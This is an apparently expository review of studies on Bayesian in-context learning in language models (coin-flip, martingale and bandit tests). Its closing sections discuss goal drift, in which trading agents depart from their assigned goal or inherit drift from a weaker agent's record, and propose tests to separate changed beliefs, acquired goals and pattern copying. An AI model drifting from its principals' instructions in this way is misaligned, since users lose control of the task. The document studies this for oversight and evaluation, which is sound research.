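If the examples are independent once the concept is known, their order shouldn't matter. Suppose a model considers only two concepts, "nationality" and "occupation", and finds them equally likely. A nationality follows a name with probability 0.9 under the first and 0.2 under the second. If the examples give nationalities for Einstein and Gandhi, the probability of seeing both is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 under "nationality" and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 under "occupation", so the model should be 95% sure of "nationality". Swapping the examples leaves both products unchanged.

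Text rarely has such a simple structure. In Xie and colleagues' model, the words of a document form a sequence whose order matters, and their derivation treats separate examples as only approximately independent. They trained small transformers and LSTMs on artificial documents of this kind. These networks learned from context but were sensitive to the order of the examples.

### Imagining the next toss

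Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the proposal using the *martingale property*, which means that imagined data shouldn't change a forecast on average. Chen and colleagues' test with imagined pulls relies on the same property. After one head, an ideal learner with a uniform prior gives heads a probability of 2/3. Another head would raise the forecast to 3/4 and a tail would lower it to 1/2, so the average is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2, which is 2/3 again. If a model's forecast instead rose to 0.9 after an imagined head and fell to 0.5 after an imagined tail, the average would be 0.77, so its forecast of heads would have risen without any new data.

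Falck and colleagues give the example of a company running a drug trial with 100 patients. It has results for 50 and asks a language model to fill in the rest. The order of the patients carries no information, so the forecast for patient 100 shouldn't depend on whether the model has already filled in patient 51's result.

In Falck and colleagues' main experiment, the models saw 50 tosses of a coin that lands heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time, and then continued the sequence. Over 25 further tosses, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 mostly stayed within the range expected of an ideal learner, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 further tosses, the models left that range more often. When normally distributed numbers replaced the coin tosses, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on short written records of symptoms and disease.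 Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

Occasional errors may explain part of the failure on long sequences. Falck and colleagues point out that a model with a small probability of error at each step will probably make one somewhere in a long continuation. At 1% per step, the chance of at least one error is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100.

The other difficulty is the prior. A lever in the dynamic bandits pays out with probability 0.1 or 0.9 and switches between the two with probability 0.1 at each step. After one win, an ideal learner forecasts a win with probability 0.76 on the next pull, 0.70 on the one after that, and about 0.5 in the distant future. It follows Bayes' rule, but its forecasts lack the martingale property because it believes that the lever changes. The test can therefore rule out an ideal learner that treats the tosses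 as interchangeable, but not one that suspects the order matters, which is a reasonable suspicion about most text. The company with the drug trial would still have a bad forecast.

Researchers have since used the property outside coin-flip tests. *Martingale Score* (2025) checks whether a model's initial confidence predicts how it will revise its opinion, which it shouldn't if the model revises only in response to evidence. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the property to a model's successive answers to the same question.

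### Coins that change

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) drew a more favourable conclusion from small open models, including Gemma 2, Phi-2, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and OLMoE. They tested most of them before and after instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. Every model leaned towards heads when asked about a coin in 50 phrasings. Telling the untuned models how often the coin lands heads made little difference, and they still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. The tuned models did somewhat better. Showing the models actual flips worked better than describing the coin. Three flips considerably improved the forecasts of Llama 3.1 8B, although 100 flips didn't remove the error.

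In another experiment, the coin changed halfway through. It landed heads 75% of the time for 50 flips and 25% of the time for the next 50. Gupta and colleagues compared the models with a learner that keeps a count α for heads and β for tails but gradually forgets both:

α ← γα + 1 after heads, β ← γβ + 1 after tails

At each flip, the learner also multiplies the other count by γ. It forecasts heads with probability α/(α + β). With γ = 1 it is the ideal learner for a coin that never changes, and lower values make it forget faster. The next table shows the formula's forecasts for some of the fitted values of γ after ten flips in two different orders, starting with both counts at 1.

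| Model | Fitted γ | Forecast of heads after five tails, then five heads | Forecast of heads after five heads, then five tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal learner, fixed coin | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 2 2B, tuned | 0.31 | >0.99 | <0.01 |

Some forgetting makes sense because the coin did change, and a learner that allows for change should give recent flips more weight, as Yu and Cohen's ideal learner does with runs of letters. But a γ of 0.31 gives the latest flip about 69% of the total weight, which is far too much for a coin that changed once in 100 flips. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the models' errors to poor starting beliefs rather than faulty updating, which is hard to accept for the models with the lowest fitted γ. They also suggest that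 tuned models generally forget faster, but among the three pairs in their results, tuning lowered γ in Gemma and Llama and raised it in Mistral.

### What order sensitivity costs

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that irrelevant order affects models' forecasts, but ask how much worse it makes them. They compared lightly smoothed forecasts from two Qwen2.5 models with those of an ideal learner after 256 coin flips. The average extra penalty was 0.020 bits per forecast for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 for the 14-billion-parameter one. For a fair coin, 0.020 bits is the penalty for giving heads a probability of 58% instead of 50%. An error of that size hardly affects a forecaster's score, but it could change the decision on a close bet.

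They traced much of the sensitivity to order to the signals that mark each item's place in a transformer's input sequence. When they restarted the position numbers at every example, the effect of order on the 7B model's coin forecasts shrank by a factor of about 21, but the forecasts became slightly worse overall. They also trained small transformers from scratch on coins with fixed biases. Only those with position signals were sensitive to order, and only slightly. Order was irrelevant to the next flip in this training, so the small networks' sensitivity looks like a by-product of their design.

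Chlon and colleagues could also read the numbers of heads and flips from the models' activations. To check whether the 7B model used these counts, they copied a small part of its activations from one sequence into another with different counts. This restored up to 88% of the difference between the two forecasts, while copying random parts of the same size had almost no effect. The 7B model therefore has a readable belief about the coin and uses it, which the studies of recurrent networks often couldn't establish.

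In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed 100 coin flips, one per conversational turn, to seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The forecasts moved in the right direction, more clearly in the larger models. Compared with an ideal learner's forecasts, those of the smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, and those of the larger models often went too far towards 0 or 1. Showing the same flips in a single prompt could also change the forecast, especially in the smaller models.

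*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) tested commercial models on a different problem, predicting the outputs of an unknown function on whole numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o all became more certain as evidence arrived and moved towards the right class of function, but a model trained for the task was far better calibrated. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) gave language models the same observations in different orders and found that they could finish with different beliefs, whereas a standard statistical method reached the same final state every time.

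### Equal forecasts, unequal confidence

A forecast, like a lever's average payout, doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. With a uniform prior, an ideal learner that has seen one head in two tosses raises its forecast of heads from 0.50 to 0.60 after another head, but one that has seen twenty heads in forty raises it only to 0.51. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this difference to measure how many coin tosses a language model's belief is worth. They gave the model some evidence, added 16 new tosses, and compared how much the old and new evidence affected its estimate.

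The researchers presented the old evidence either as a complete list of tosses or as a summary of the counts. An ideal learner would form the same belief from either, so comparing them is a same-belief test. Unlike most such tests, it also tracks how the belief changes with new evidence. They tested nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and several generations of Qwen.

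All nine models weighted the evidence incorrectly in at least one format. Across the models and two ways of asking, 64 tosses counted as 20 to 53 tosses when listed and as 9 to 151 when summarised. Suppose the summary reports 32 heads in 64 tosses, and 4 of the 16 new tosses land heads. An ideal learner's estimate of the chance of heads falls from 0.50 to 0.45. If the summary counts as only 9 tosses, the estimate falls to 0.34, and if it counts as 151, to about 0.48. The largest models were no closer to the correct weight than the smallest.

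The effect of new tosses also depended on their layout. In three models, they had almost no effect on the prediction of the next toss when they continued the original line of 64, but the same tosses changed the prediction when they were on a separate line.

Li and colleagues suggest that the models don't keep a running count but work out each answer from the text they reread, so the format of the text affects the result. Reasoning in words largely removed this effect. When three of the Qwen models wrote out the counts before answering, 64 tosses were worth 58 to 67 in either format. The models then relied on the written total even when they had miscounted.

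Among the newest commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both formats a weight close to 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the list. Claude's reasoning step can't be switched off, so its result may depend on counts written out while reasoning. The older failures therefore still occur in current models, but not equally in all of them.

None of these experiments gives the model a reason to prefer one order of tosses or one format over another. When its responses differ between orders or formats, an inference error or a belief that the coin can change explains the difference better than a goal about the past.

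### From forecasts to bandits

In a bandit problem, a model has to act on its forecasts, and good forecasts alone are not enough. Suppose one lever wins 60% of the time and another 40%, and a player tries each once. In 16% of games, the worse lever wins and the better one loses. In another 48%, the results match and the player has to guess. A player who commits to the apparent winner after these two tries ends up with the worse lever 40% of the time, even if every forecast was correct.

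*Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) compared several earlier language models, including GPT-4, with Thompson sampling and UCB on bandits with two to five levers. The models often settled early on a poor lever unless the prompt called for exploration. Other research had focused on more elaborate help, such as step-by-step reasoning and summaries of past results. These findings are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, whose coin forecasts already differ from those of GPT-4's generation.

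The effect of the prompt suggests that the models committed early because they hadn't identified the task as one that required exploration. This is a simpler explanation than loyalty to a lever that had once produced a reward. An instruction to explore changes how the model interprets the task without adding evidence about the levers, and a long context might also change that interpretation.

### Drift in long tasks

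Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, studied agents that work for a long time towards a goal given in their instructions. They use *goal drift* to mean that an agent departs from its assigned goal, compared with a neutral baseline, because it has met competing goals or first had to pursue another goal as a means to the assigned one. The agents trade stocks in a simulation, where drift can show up in the profits from their choices. For example, an agent that has to build up capital before it can spend money on its assigned goal might keep accumulating capital when it no longer needs to.

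All the agents drifted from their goal more in settings that required them to adapt over a long period and pressured them to abandon it. More and less capable models differed widely in how well they kept to the goal. The researchers varied the set-up to find the cause and found evidence that agents become more prone to copying patterns as the context grows.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeated the trading task with newer models, which largely kept to their goals. But when the researchers started them off with a record of a weaker agent's drifting behaviour, they often drifted too. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted. The newer models could evidently follow the instruction in this task, so the drift depended on what else was in their context.

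Such drift has at least three possible explanations. The context may have changed the agent's estimate of what it is being asked to do. That estimate may still be correct, but the agent may have acquired a different goal. Or the agent may just be continuing the pattern of its earlier actions. Three changes to the context could help distinguish these explanations.

| Reading of the drift | Repeat the original instruction | Attribute the earlier actions to someone else | Replace the context with a summary |
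|---|---|---|---|
| Changed estimate of the request | Drift stops until there is new evidence that the user wants something else | Drift weakens if it came from the earlier actions, but not if it came from other people's messages | Drift continues if the summary keeps the evidence about what the user wants |
| Changed goal | Drift continues, although the agent can state the instruction correctly | Little effect | Drift continues if the summary carries the new goal |
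| Continued pattern | Drift may weaken, but the pattern is still there to copy | Little effect if the agent copies any nearby pattern; a larger one if it copies only its own actions | Drift stops once the individual actions are gone, even if the facts remain |

### Repeating the instruction

If the agent is unsure what its user wants, repeating the instruction works like a revealed-state test, with the user's wishes as the hidden state. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that its user wants A rather than B. As a step towards A, it makes five trades that favour B, and the user doesn't object. If silence after each trade is twice as likely from a user who wants B, the agent should now be 63% sure that the user wants B. If a repeated instruction is 50 times as likely from a user who wants A, hearing it again lowers the probability of B to 3%. It would then take five more trades without an objection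 to bring that probability back above one half.

So even on the belief reading, drift can return after a reminder. How soon it returns helps distinguish inference from pattern copying. An agent that is inferring the user's wishes should need new evidence before it drifts again, such as another series of trades that pass without comment. One that is copying a pattern may drift again as soon as the reminder is no longer the most recent thing in its context.

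The coin experiments show that an instruction can lose influence even when there is no competing goal. Gupta and colleagues found that the models they tested followed actual flips more closely than a stated bias. Li and colleagues told models to assume a certain probability of heads, then showed them new tosses. No model revised the instructed figure when asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, but four of the six models they ran locally did when asked for the probability of heads on the next toss. Whether a model treats an instruction as binding or as one more piece of evidence can therefore depend on how a question is worded. If a single reminder fails to stop the drift, that is only weak evidence that the goal has changed.

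### Changing who acted

Here the hidden fact is what the user wants, and only the user's reaction, or lack of one, is evidence about it. As with the bandit players, the agent's own actions are not evidence. But language models train mostly on text by people who usually knew what they were trying to do, so in that text a series of purchases is good evidence of the buyer's aim. A model that interprets its own actions the same way will mistake its errors for signs of what it is supposed to do. The decision-pretrained transformer had a similar problem after training on experts' records.

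On Xie and colleagues' account, this also blurs the line between inferring and copying. Given a record of profit-seeking trades, a model may infer that a profit-seeking trader is writing it and continue accordingly. The model would then be continuing a pattern because of an inference about who wrote the record, not about what the user wants.

*Inherited Goal Drift* comes close to the attribution test, but it changes which actions are in the context by giving a strong model a weak agent's record to continue. The result shows that an agent can drift without having chosen the earlier actions itself, which fits the pattern reading. It doesn't rule out the belief reading, since the record could also mislead the model about its task. It also doesn't fully rule out a changed goal, because the record might have induced one.

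A more direct test would show two groups of agents the same record of trades, telling one group that the trades were their own and the other that they came from a previous trader who had ignored the instructions. If the second group drifts much less, the agents aren't copying every pattern they see. If both groups drift equally, simple copying becomes more plausible. Both groups must also start with the same shares, since an agent that has kept its original goal may have good reason to trade differently if its portfolio is different.

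### Summarising the context

The weights of a deployed language model normally stay fixed during a task, so any goal it acquires along the way must be carried in the context. Replacing that context with a summary can help show what the goal depends on, provided the experimenter controls what the summary includes. If the agent writes the summary, it may record the new goal as the original assignment. Someone else could write a summary that keeps the original instruction, the messages from other people and the current holdings, but omits the list of trades. If the drift then disappears, it probably depended on that list.

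Li and colleagues' results complicate this, although they concern beliefs about coins and not goals. A summary can have several times the influence of the record it replaces, or much less. If five of the eight messages an agent has received from its user favour profit, a sentence giving these numbers may change its estimate of the user's wishes more or less than the messages did. The drift might then weaken because the agent gives the evidence less weight, even if the pattern played no part. The experimenter could check this by asking the agent what its user wants before and after the summary replaces the record, then sending both versions of the agent the same new message and asking again. If their answers change by different amounts, the summary has altered more than the pattern.

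An agent that says its user wants A while working towards B would look more like one whose goal has changed. But copying could produce the same mismatch, because an agent can answer a question correctly and still continue the old series of trades. It would help to offer the agent a way of achieving B that doesn't involve trading and resembles nothing in the record. An agent that has acquired B as a goal has a reason to take the offer, while one that is repeating its earlier trades has no pattern to follow.
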